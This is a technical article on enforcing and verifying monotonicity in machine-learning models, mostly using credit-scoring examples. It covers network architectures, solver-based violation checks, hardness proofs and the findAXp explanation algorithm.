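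A modeller can keep a weight non-negative by training a free parameter and using its square or exponential as the weight. If the score has to be monotone only in income, the weights from income to the first layer and all weights in later layers must be non-negative. The other features' first-layer weights can have any sign. For a feature that should lower the score, the modeller reverses the sign of the input.

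Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ has a negative output weight but is still monotone, since it rises with slope 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat elsewhere. In the hump function the negative weight is twice as large, so the output falls after $x = 1$. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how to write any ReLU network as the difference of two monotone networks with non-negative weights. For the hump function, these are $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, and the output falls wherever the second rises faster than the first.

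### The price of non-negative weights

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases along any straight line. Mikulincer and Reichman prove this by showing that each layer preserves convexity. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex when the weights are non-negative. ReLU then takes the larger of 0 and this sum, and the larger of two convex functions is also convex.

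For a credit score, this means each extra $1,000 of income would have to add at least as much to the score as the previous $1,000. The network cannot represent diminishing returns, however large it is, even in a function as simple as one that rises to 1 and then stays flat.

Mikulincer and Reichman state that every such network approximates $\sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of at least 1/8 somewhere. This can be checked at the points 0, 1/4 and 1. Suppose $N$ is convex and its error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Then $N(0) \le \varepsilon$ and $N(1) \le 1 + \varepsilon$. Convexity keeps $N(\tfrac14)$ at or below the straight line between the network's values at 0 and 1, so $N(\tfrac14) \le \tfrac14 + \varepsilon$. But $\sqrt{\tfrac14} = \tfrac12$, so $N(\tfrac14) \ge \tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. Both bounds on $N(\tfrac14)$ can hold only if $\varepsilon \ge \tfrac18$.

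The restriction also affects features that the modeller left unconstrained. *Hidden Monotonicity* notes that a ReLU network is still convex when its first layer has negative weights, as long as the later layers have none. If a lender constrains income in this way and leaves age free, the score can fall and then rise with age, but it cannot rise and then fall. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026) describes a remedy, the scalable monotonic network of Kim and Lee. Each hidden layer has three streams of units, one of which carries the unconstrained features and has unrestricted weights. The output is then increasing in the constrained feature and can depend on the others in any way.

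Activation functions that level off on both sides avoid the convexity problem but have other limitations. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of threshold units, which return 0 or 1, can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired with non-negative weights. Two layers are not enough. Suppose an applicant with one point in each of two advantages should score 1, and applicants with two points in one and none in the other should score 0. Every threshold unit that is on for the first applicant is also on for at least one of the other two, so their scores must add up to at least 1 instead of 0.

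For some monotone functions, the number of units a threshold network needs provably grows exponentially with the number of features if its weights must be non-negative, but only polynomially if they are unrestricted. Negative weights can therefore make a network much smaller even when the function it computes is monotone.

Threshold units have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train them, and in practice modellers use the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent instead. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) describe two drawbacks of these functions: their slopes are close to zero over much of their input range, which can slow training badly, and a network built from them can only produce bounded outputs. *Efficient Temporal Point Processes via Monotone Alternating Splines* (2026) finds that saturation with these activations,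 and convexity with another kind, prevent monotone networks from reproducing standard models of event timing.

### Architectures that avoid the convexity limit

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, combined maxima and minima. The network computes many linear functions of the input, divides them into groups, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups:

$$f(x) = \min_k \max_j \big(w^{(k,j)} \cdot x - t^{(k,j)}\big).$$

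Linear functions with positive weights are increasing, and taking their maximum or minimum preserves monotonicity. The maxima produce convex parts and the minimum produces concave ones. For instance, $\min(\max(0, x), 1)$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays there.

Sill proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. The proof uses a fine grid over the inputs, with one group for each grid point. Each group outputs the target's value at its point for all inputs below that point, and its output rises steeply once any feature exceeds its value at that point. The minimum over all groups is then close to the target's value at the next grid point above the input.

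Sill also compared the design with ordinary networks at predicting the ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. Without early stopping, an ordinary network with two hidden units had a test error of 4.22 and one with eight had 5.56, though the larger network fitted the training data much better. A linear model had a test error of 4.09. Early stopping reduced the ordinary networks' error to about 3.8, and the monotone networks reached between 3.43 and 3.71. This suggests that the true relation is roughly monotone and that the ordinary networks' extra flexibility let them fit noise. The monotone networks had a slight advantage in the comparison because they started training from the linear model's weights.

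Min-max networks are hard to train because each example adjusts only the one linear function that determines its output. According to *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024), training often gets stuck for this reason. The paper replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, so every linear function receives some gradient and the network is still guaranteed to be monotone. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum. The paper proves that the result is monotone and can approximate any monotone function, though the approximation proof sets the small networks to the identity, so it relies only on the min-max structure.

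Lattice networks store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. The model is monotone in income if each corner's value is at least that of the neighbouring corner with lower income. These conditions are linear inequalities on the stored values. They guarantee monotonicity exactly, and the function can still curve upward or downward. But even a grid with only two values per feature has $2^d$ corners for $d$ features, or about 268 million for 28 features, so practical designs combine many small lattices.

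Other designs keep the usual layers and mix activation functions. Every activation function $\sigma$ has a point reflection, $\sigma'(z) = -\sigma(-z)$, which is also increasing but levels off on the opposite side. For ReLU this is $\min(0, z)$. With it, two layers of non-negative weights can represent the function that rises and then stays flat:

$$1 + \sigma'(\mathrm{relu}(x) - 1) = \min(1, \mathrm{relu}(x)).$$

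*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a monotone network design by Runje and Shankaranarayana. The design fixes the sign of the first-layer weights for each constrained feature, leaves the other first-layer weights free, and makes all later weights non-negative. Each layer contains units with a convex activation, its reflection and a bounded function. Sartor and colleagues prove that the bounded function is unnecessary, because four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if activations that level off on the left alternate with activations that level off on the right.

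They also show that two consecutive layers of non-positive weights with ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of non-negative weights with reflected ReLU between them. As a result, a four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, although one with only non-negative weights cannot. The credit-scoring company FICO also uses pairs of negative weights. According to its *Trusted AI*, FICO gives each node a polarity and requires a positive weight between nodes of the same polarity and a negative weight between nodes of opposite polarity. In its example, a weight of −2.2 followed by one of −1.7 has an increasing effect overall.

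Sartor and colleagues' own architecture removes the restriction on weights altogether. Each layer splits its weight matrix $W$ into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b.$$

The first term increases with $x$ because its weights are positive. The second also increases because its weights are negative and $\sigma(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises. $W$ can therefore take any values during training, and the sign of each weight determines which form of the activation that connection uses. Standard random starting weights also work, whereas layers with weights of a fixed sign can start with nearly all units inactive.

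Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limit how steep the network can be. If no slope of $g$ is below $-\lambda$, then $g + \lambda x_i$ is monotone in feature $i$. The hump function's slope is never below −1, so adding $x$ makes the slope 2 between 0 and 1 and 0 above 1. The guarantee is exact for any chosen subset of features.

MKAN (Krasnov and colleagues, 2026) is a monotone version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. MKAN describes each curve by a list of coefficients, each equal to the previous one plus an exponential, so the coefficients always increase. The curve therefore increases too, though it can bend in either direction. According to Krasnov and colleagues, an earlier version, MonoKAN, is monotone only for some parameter values and needs a correction step during training.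 MKAN is monotone in every feature, and they leave constraints on a chosen subset to later work. With a fixed cut-off, MKAN is the fully monotone classifier that findAXp requires, but a lender could use it only if every feature had a known direction.

### Penalties and certified training

A modeller can also keep an ordinary network and add a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, for example

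$$\rho \sum_n \max\!\Big(0,\, -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_n)\Big)^2.$$

This penalty is easy to implement and works with any architecture, but it does not guarantee monotonicity. It is summed only over the points where training evaluates it. At inputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the hump function has a slope of +1 and incurs no penalty, yet its output decreases once the input exceeds 1. Sartor and colleagues likewise argue that penalties applied to the training examples enforce monotonicity only near the data. Even at those examples, the trained network may incur a small penalty if that allows a better fit.

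Certified training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a check to training with penalties. Once the network is trained, the modeller uses an optimisation solver to search for violations of monotonicity over the whole input range. If the network fails, the modeller strengthens the penalty and retrains. The guarantee covers only a finished network that has passed. The check can be slow. Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

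### Results on tabular data

Researchers usually compare these models on five tabular datasets, in which only some features have a designated direction: 4 of 13 in COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending, 5 of 28 in Loan Defaulter, 2 of 13 in Heart Disease, 3 of 7 in Auto MPG, and 8 of 280 in Blog Feedback. The figures in the table are from Sartor and colleagues, except those for smooth min-max, MonoKAN and MKAN, which are from Krasnov and colleagues. The first three columns show test accuracy in percent (higher is better). The Auto MPG column shows mean squared error and the Blog Feedback column shows root mean squared error (lower is better for both).

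| Model | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease | Auto MPG | Blog Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 | 63.7 | – | – | 0.176 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 10.31 | 0.154 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 10.14 | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 13.34 | 0.161 |
| Certified training | 68.8 | 65.2 | – | – | 0.159 |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 8.37 | 0.154 |
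| Three-stream layers (Kim and Lee) | 69.3 | 65.0 | 88 | 7.44 | 0.150 |
| Limited slope (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 7.58 | 0.160 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5 | 65.4 | 88.5 | 7.51 | 0.192 |
| Split weights (Sartor and colleagues, 2025) | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 7.34 | 0.149 |
| MonoKAN (2025) | 69.0 | 65.3 | 89.0 | 6.2 | 0.155 |
| MKAN (2026) | 69.6 | 65.5 | 89.6 | 6.7 | 0.154 |

The split-weight network of Sartor and colleagues performs best overall, with the best result on Heart Disease and Blog Feedback and near-best results elsewhere. MKAN is slightly ahead on COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, but Krasnov and colleagues did not compare it with the split-weight network, and a 0.1-point lead between separate papers means little. Their error on Auto MPG is uncertain by ±4.2, which is too much to rank it against the others. Smooth min-max does better in variants that they list separately,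 with 0.154 on Blog Feedback and 91.3% on Heart Disease.

Non-negative weights with a sigmoid, the oldest approach, come within 0.3 points of the best result on two of the three classification tasks, COMPAS and Loan Defaulter. The designs published since 2023 improve on it more on Auto MPG, where they reduce the error by about 19% to 40%. These figures don't measure how much accuracy a network loses by being monotonic, because neither comparison includes an unconstrained network on these datasets.

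Models with similar accuracy can also have different explanations. Sartor and colleagues illustrate how the output of a monotone network with bounded activations flattens out beyond the range of the training data, while the output of their ReLU-based network continues the trend. For an applicant whose income is higher than any in the training data, an explanation of the first network would show almost no effect of further income, while an explanation of the second could show a large effect.

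## How often trained models break monotonicity, and how to check

The tree for the thirteen applicants and the hump function are small enough to check by hand. Real models can have hundreds of trees or units, and the most common check is to plot the prediction against the feature.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The modeller picks a value $v$ for feature $i$, gives it to everyone in the dataset, leaves their other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

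$$\mathrm{PD}_i(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x^{(m)}_{-i}\big),$$

where $x^{(m)}_{-i}$ stands for the other features of person $m$. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve.

Averaging predictions over people can hide violations of monotonicity. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and $x_2$ is +1 for half the people and −1 for the other half. The average prediction at $x_1 = v$ is $\tfrac12 v - \tfrac12 v = 0$, so the plot for $x_1$ is flat, even though each person's prediction rises with slope 1 if $x_2 = +1$ and falls with slope 1 if $x_2 = -1$. If $x_2$ were +1 for 80% of people, the plot would rise with slope 0.6, but the prediction would still fall for the other 20%.

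The unconstrained tree for the thirteen applicants has the same problem. If nobody has a high income, the applicant with savings gets 8 and the other twelve get 0, an average of 0.62. If everyone has a high income, they all get 5. The plot therefore rises from 0.62 to 5, even though the applicant with savings drops from 8 to 5.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves leave out the averaging and show one curve per person. For the thirteen applicants, twelve curves rise from 0 to 5 and one falls from 8 to 5. If the model's prediction should increase with the plotted feature, any fall in an ICE curve is a violation, since only that feature changes along the curve. A fall in a partial dependence curve also proves a violation, because an average cannot fall unless at least one person's prediction falls. However, a rising partial dependence curve does not rule out a violation.

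ICE plots can miss violations too, because they cover only the combinations of other features that occur in the dataset. In the previous section's network, $\mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x + z - 1)$, $x$ is income and $z$ is debt. If everyone in the data has $z = 0$ and the plot covers incomes from 0 to 1, every curve rises, but a new applicant's score would fall with each increase in income if they had $z = 1$.

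A plot can also miss a dip between the plotted values, as a plot of the rejected applicant's estimates would if it skipped $40,000. Thousands of curves are hard to read, so modellers often plot only a sample of people. A random sample of five of the thirteen applicants would have a 62% chance of leaving out the one with savings.

In a notebook on credit-card defaults, Hall trains XGBoost on data from 30,000 customers in Taiwan, with monotonicity constraints on all 23 features, and checks the model with both kinds of plot. The constraints guarantee monotonicity, but a plot can still reveal a constraint with the wrong sign or on the wrong column. It cannot show whether the intended direction was right. Hall takes each direction from the sign of the feature's correlation with default, even for a bill amount whose correlation is only −0.005.

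### Searching a black-box model for violations

A modeller can also test pairs of inputs by drawing a random input, raising the feature and comparing the two outputs. Any violation this finds is real, but rare violations are easy to miss. If one pair in 10,000 is a violation, a test of 1,000 random pairs will find none about 90% of the time.

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, propose a more directed search called verification-based testing. It uses an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The solver needs to see a model's internals, so the method first builds a simpler model that it can inspect:

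1. Query the black-box model on many inputs, most of them random, and train a decision tree to reproduce its predictions.
2. Translate the tree into logical conditions for two inputs, and ask the solver for a pair in which one input is higher in the chosen feature, equal in the others, and gets a lower class.
3. Generate more such pairs by forbidding values that the solver has already used, or by reversing one of the tests on a path through the tree.
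4. Run the pairs through the black-box model. If it also violates monotonicity on one of them, the search is over. Otherwise, add the black-box model's predictions for these inputs to the tree's training data, retrain the tree and return to step 2.

Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate step 2 with a small tree that grades loans. For applicants whose contract length is below 10, the tree grants a high loan from an income of $30,000. For contracts of 10 or longer, it grants only a medium loan until income reaches $50,000. The solver returns two applicants who both earn $30,000 and have contract lengths of 9 and 10. The longer contract lowers the loan from high to medium. The tree's five training examples contain no such reversal.

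Sharma and Wehrheim evaluated their method on 90 models, which they made by training nine kinds of classifier on ten datasets. For each dataset, they chose two to ten features in which they expected the model to be monotone. They compared their method with adaptive random testing, which chooses random pairs far from those already tried, and property-based testing, which uses a general tool for generating software tests. Each of these two methods used at most about 1,000 test pairs.

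Verification-based testing found violations in 68 of the 90 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. Verification-based testing was also the fastest on every model. But the other methods found violations in nine models where it found none. All nine came from two datasets on which the classifiers had low accuracy, and the decision trees probably imitated these classifiers poorly.

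At least one method found a violation in 75 of the 80 models that had no monotonicity constraint. Some of these models probably violated it because they had learned the opposite direction from the one Sharma and Wehrheim expected, not because their outputs rise and then fall. Verification-based testing found violations in eight of the ten logistic regression models, and with two classes the score of such a model can only rise or only fall with a feature.

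The other ten models were trained using LightGBM with monotonicity constraints. Verification-based testing found violations in two of them, and the random methods found none. Sharma and Wehrheim do not identify the cause. It could be a software bug or a target with more than two classes, since constraining each class score separately does not guarantee a monotone prediction.

If the solver finds no violating pair, it has proved only that the decision tree is monotone. The black-box model may still have violations that the tree does not reproduce.

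### Finding and repairing violations in a network

A modeller who has a network's weights can give the network itself to the solver. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) do this for ReLU networks in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. They encode each unit as two conditions, one for when it is active and one for when it is not. They write these conditions for two copies of the network, require the inputs to differ only in the chosen feature, and ask the solver for a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order. If the output is supposed to increase with the feature, the solver either returns such a pair or proves that the network is monotone in that feature over the whole input range.

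This search can be slow even for tiny networks. Sivaraman and colleagues used a network with three layers of 12 hidden units for fuel consumption data (Auto MPG). Finding the pair with the largest violation in a single feature took 48 minutes.

A search that starts from one given input is much faster, because only the chosen feature of the other input can vary. Sivaraman and colleagues used this search on the best-performing ordinary network for each of four datasets, counting the data points that belong to at least one violating pair. The table shows the results for test data.

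| Dataset and prediction | Feature | Test points with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, fuel efficiency | Weight | 6.4% |
| | Engine displacement | 53.0% |
| | Weight, displacement and horsepower together | 54.7% |
| Boston Housing, house price | Number of rooms | 7.9% |
| | Crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart Disease, presence of disease | Resting blood pressure | 74.9% |
| | Cholesterol | 88.0% |
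| | Blood pressure and cholesterol together | 98.9% |
| Adult, income level | Capital gain | 1.4% |
| | Weekly working hours | 19.6% |

The two figures for Adult may be swapped, since the paper's counts of violations are much higher for capital gain than for working hours. The heart disease figures come from only about 60 patients per test set.

These percentages include violations of any size, and the other input in a pair can lie anywhere in the feature's range. A patient counts even if the model predicts only slightly higher risk at her actual cholesterol level than at some extreme level that no patient in the data has. The figures therefore show that violations are common, but not that they often change a decision.

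Sivaraman and colleagues also repair the predictions without changing the network. For a set $S$ of features in which the output should increase, they replace $f$ with its upper envelope,

$$f^u(x) = \max\{\, f(x') : x'_i \le x_i \text{ for } i \in S,\ x'_j = x_j \text{ for } j \notin S \,\}.$$

The upper envelope replaces an applicant's prediction with the network's highest prediction among all inputs with the same or lower values in $S$ and identical values elsewhere. Raising a feature in $S$ only adds inputs to this set, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope uses the lowest prediction among inputs with the same or higher values in $S$, again with identical values elsewhere.

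When $S$ contains several features, the search has to vary them together. The highest prediction may belong to someone with both a lower income and a shorter job history, and a search along either feature alone would miss that person. Sivaraman and colleagues show that combining separate searches can produce a function that is still not monotone.

The choice of envelope can affect who gets a loan. Suppose the four incomes in the rejected applicant's example are the only possible ones.

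| Income | Original estimate | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $35,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| $40,000 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| $45,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With a cut-off of 0.50, the upper envelope approves her from $35,000 and the lower envelope only from $45,000. Both envelopes are monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever fits the training data better, but that fit provides little information about this applicant.

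The repair hardly affected accuracy. On the heart disease data, accuracy stayed at 85%, which suggests that few of the violations had changed the predicted class. But the repaired model has no explicit formula, and every prediction requires running the solver, which took up to a few seconds in these experiments. This is a problem for black-box explanation methods, which may need thousands of predictions to explain one decision. Querying the original network instead would save time, but the explanation would then describe a model that the lender does not use.

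Violating pairs can also be used to train the network. Sivaraman and colleagues searched for violations around each training point, added the inputs they found to the training data and retrained the network. For regression, they relabeled the point and the inputs that conflicted with it with the average of the network's predictions for them. For classification, they gave the new inputs the training point's label. On average, this removed 62% of the violations on test data. On Boston Housing, with the crime rate as the constrained feature, it also reduced the mean squared error from 14.37 to 11.66, and adding the envelope reduced it to 11.07. Retraining alone does not guarantee monotonicity, so the envelope is still necessary.

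### Why proving monotonicity is hard

Once a solver has found a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on both inputs. To prove that a network is monotone, the solver has to rule out a violation for every possible pair of inputs. A ReLU network is linear within any one pattern of active units, so the problem is easy there. But $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ patterns. For the 36 hidden units in the Auto MPG network, that is about 69 billion, and each of the two inputs can have its own pattern. Many patterns never occur, and solvers can exclude large groups of them at once.

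Even so, the problem is co-NP-complete. The earliest proof appears to be in Wurm (2025), *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*. Co-NP-completeness means that a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. A September 2026 paper by Wurm credits the 2025 result and gives a particularly simple construction.

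The construction turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a formula such as "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$)", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. No known algorithm can do this quickly for every large formula. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a few units compute a value between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If there are $m$ clauses with values $c_1, \dots, c_m$, a further unit computes

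$$g = \mathrm{relu}\big(c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m-1)\big).$$

This is 1 when all the clauses are true. If no assignment makes them all true, $g$ is 0 everywhere, including at inputs between 0 and 1.

The last step adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and makes the output $\mathrm{relu}(g - t)$. For "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$)", setting $a$ to false and $b$ to true gives $g = 1$, and the output then falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. For "$a$ and (not $a$)", the two clause values never add up to more than 1, so $g$ and the output are always 0 and the network is monotone. In general, the output never falls as $t$ rises exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking monotonicity in every ReLU network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

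Wurm also shows that, for sigmoid networks, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. These results concern the worst case, so a solver may still finish quickly on a particular network. A modeller who needs a guarantee every time can avoid the search by choosing an architecture that is monotone by design.

### Checking tree ensembles

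A single decision tree is easy to check. Two leaves can contain inputs that differ only in income if their conditions on the other features are compatible. A program can compare the values of every such pair. In the tree for the thirteen applicants, it would find the leaves with values 8 and 5.

In a sum of trees, each input reaches one leaf per tree, and the number of possible combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe the same contrast between single trees and ensembles for a related problem, finding the smallest change to an input that changes its class. Their algorithm solves it for a single tree in time proportional to the tree's size, but the problem is NP-complete for ensembles.

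A short construction shows that monotonicity is also hard to check for tree ensembles. It turns a logical formula with $m$ clauses into an ensemble with one small tree per clause and an added yes/no feature $t$. Every tree returns 0 if $t$ is "no". If $t$ is "yes", a tree returns −1 when its clause is true and $m - 1$ when its clause is false. If all clauses are true, switching $t$ to "yes" lowers the sum by $m$. If at least one clause is false, its $m - 1$ cancels the −1 from each of the others, so the sum does not fall. The ensemble is therefore increasing in $t$ exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Since a violating pair is again quick to check, the problem is co-NP-complete for sums of trees.

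Several tools can check tree ensembles of practical size for monotonicity. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances (2020)* uses a solver to look for two inputs that violate monotonicity. If the solver runs out of time, the method divides the input range in two and tries each part. The method confirmed that constrained XGBoost models trained on the simulated data from the XGBoost documentation were monotone.

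*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a tool that treats verification as an optimisation problem and is useful when an exact answer would take too long. At any time, Veritas can report a lower and an upper bound on the quantity of interest. For monotonicity, this quantity could be the largest drop in output when a feature rises. A positive lower bound would then prove a violation, and an upper bound of zero would prove that there is none.

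*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) used a solver to check models that predict where the ground will shift sideways in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and have four features, including peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking. All else equal, stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. The solver found a violation in an unconstrained XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy and proved that a constrained version had none.

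With the constraint, the model's accuracy fell to 69.3%, a much larger loss than in the credit-risk benchmark, where the loss was at most 2.9%. Kumar's data come from a single earthquake, so the strength of shaking may partly be a proxy for location. A model without the constraint could therefore learn local patterns that have little to do with shaking.

The constrained model also failed rules about the level of its predictions. For example, it should not predict a shift at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from the nearest riverbank or similar free edge. The training data contain only four such sites, and the ground did not shift at any of them. A monotonicity constraint can make the prediction rise with shaking, but it cannot ensure that the prediction is low enough where shaking is weak.

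Kumar also applied SHAP to inputs where the solver had found a broken rule. In some cases, the feature responsible ranked last of the four. A modeller who looked for problems only among the features with the largest attributions would have missed it.

### Violation rates from 2025 and 2026

Few recent papers report how often trained models violate monotonicity, and their figures measure different things.

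*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models (2025)* tests ten tree models on 10,000 random points each. The share of points with a violation ranges from 0.61% to 35.45%, and half the models are above 9.5%. The points come from the whole feature space rather than from a dataset, so many may not resemble any real case. The paper's examples of unstable breast cancer predictions include inputs where the standard error of the radius is −0.6, although a standard error cannot be negative. These rates are therefore not comparable with those of Sivaraman and colleagues, who started from real data points.

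*Responsiveness Verification (2025)* studies a score for allocating organ transplants. The score consists of four Cox models, a standard type of regression for survival times. Each model is simple, but the score can violate monotonicity because it switches between separate models for patients with and without cancer. The paper flags violations for 99.9% of patients under 39 and 74% of those over 60, but only 12% of those in between. For the middle group, the rate before correction for multiple tests varies from about 10% to over 50%, depending on how the analysis models interactions between features.

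*Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis (2026)* uses large pre-trained networks for tabular data to predict each person's chance of surviving beyond a series of dates, with time as one of the inputs. Any rise in this chance over time violates monotonicity and is always a model error, since anyone alive after three years was also alive after two. Across 54 datasets, the paper records the share of people whose predictions contain such a rise, and the average size of each affected person's largest rise. It removes the rises by clipping the predictions before evaluating them.

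## Logical explanations that test only the extreme values

If a classifier is fully monotone, a program can check just two inputs to prove that a set of features guarantees a prediction. This takes far less computation than a solver search, but the result can be false without monotonicity. findAXp, the algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues, relies on this check to find abductive explanations.

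### Why and why not

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, as in the first section. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a minimal set $Y$ of features that can change the class on their own. If $v$ is the input to explain and $c = \kappa(v)$ its class, this means that

$$\text{for some input } x:\quad x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \notin Y \ \text{ and } \ \kappa(x) \ne c.$$

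An abductive explanation answers "Why this class?" and a contrastive explanation answers "Why not another?". A contrastive explanation lists the features to change but, unlike a counterfactual explanation, doesn't give new values for them.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same prediction. Otherwise, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation could change the class even though all the features that guarantee the class stayed fixed. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

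### A student's grade

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate findAXp with a classifier that grades students. Each student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz $Q$, an exam $X$, homework $H$ and an optional research project $R$. The final score is

$$S = \max(0.3\,Q + 0.6\,X + 0.1\,H,\ R).$$

The grade is A from 9 points, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2 and F below that. Raising a mark never lowers the score, so the classifier is fully monotone. A student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A.

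findAXp begins with all four marks fixed and goes through them one at a time. It sets the current mark free, which means that it computes the grade once with this mark at 0 and once with it at 10. Marks that it has already freed are also at 0 in one input and at 10 in the other. If the two grades differ, findAXp fixes the current mark again and adds it to the explanation. If they agree, the mark stays free.

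| Mark set free | Lowest input | Highest input | Grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (10, 10, 5, 0) | C and A | Keep fixed |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | (10, 10, 5, 0) | E and A | Keep fixed |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A and A | Leave free |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A and A | Leave free |

The explanation is {quiz, exam}. As long as both marks are 10, the student gets an A whatever the other two are. Finding this explanation took eight classifier calls, two per feature. Four would have been enough, because A is the highest grade and the upper input was therefore certain to get it.

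A companion algorithm, findCXp, works in the opposite direction, starting with all marks free and fixing them one at a time as long as the two extremes still get different grades. With the quiz fixed at 10, the extremes get E and A, so the quiz can stay fixed. With the exam also fixed at 10, both get an A, so the exam must stay free. Homework and the project can be fixed, so the contrastive explanation is {exam}. The exam mark alone can change the grade, for example to E if it drops to 0. The quiz mark alone can also change it, so {quiz} is the other contrastive explanation.

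### Why two inputs are enough

Suppose findAXp has freed the features in a set $D$ and kept all others at their values in $v$. Let $v_L$ be the input with every feature in $D$ at its lowest value, and $v_U$ the input with every feature in $D$ at its highest. Any input $x$ that agrees with $v$ outside $D$ lies between them in every feature, so $v_L \le x \le v_U$. Full monotonicity then gives

$$\kappa(v_L) \preceq \kappa(x) \preceq \kappa(v_U).$$

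If $v_L$ and $v_U$ have the same class, $x$ must have it too. The original input $v$ also lies between the extremes, so this shared class is the original prediction. Comparing either extreme with $\kappa(v)$ is therefore unnecessary, and the published findAXp algorithm doesn't do it.

The result is also minimal. findAXp keeps a feature fixed only if freeing it gives the extremes different classes, so at least one extreme has a class other than the original. That extreme is a counterexample to any explanation that omits this feature and fixes only features findAXp had not yet freed. Freeing more features later only allows more inputs, so the counterexample remains.

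### An alarm that sounds at both ends

For example, an alarm for body temperature might be silent between 36 and 38 degrees and sound at any other temperature in its range, from 30 to 45. This alarm isn't monotone, because it goes from sounding to silent and back to sounding as the temperature rises.

Suppose findAXp is used to explain why the alarm is silent at 37 degrees. It lets the temperature vary and computes the predictions at 30 and 45. The alarm sounds at both, so the predictions agree and findAXp drops temperature from the explanation. The result is the empty set, which would mean that the alarm is silent at every temperature, even though it sounded in both tests.

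Comparing the predictions at the extremes with the original prediction fixes this case. The alarm is silent at 37 degrees but sounds at 30 and 45, so the modified algorithm keeps temperature in the explanation. The comparison does not help at 44 degrees, because the alarm sounds there and at both extremes, and the algorithm again returns the empty set. This explanation implies that the alarm always sounds, which is false at 37.

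The boosted tree for the thirteen applicants causes the same error. The unconstrained tree gives 0 points to an applicant with neither high income nor savings, 8 to one with savings only, and 5 to anyone with high income. Suppose the lender approves at 6 points or more, and findAXp is used to explain the rejection of an applicant with neither. When it frees income, the lowest input gets 0 points and the highest gets 5, so both are rejected. When it also frees savings, the lowest input still gets 0 and the highest, with both advantages, gets 5. Both are rejected again, so the explanation is empty. This implies that the lender rejects everyone, even though it would approve an applicant with only savings.

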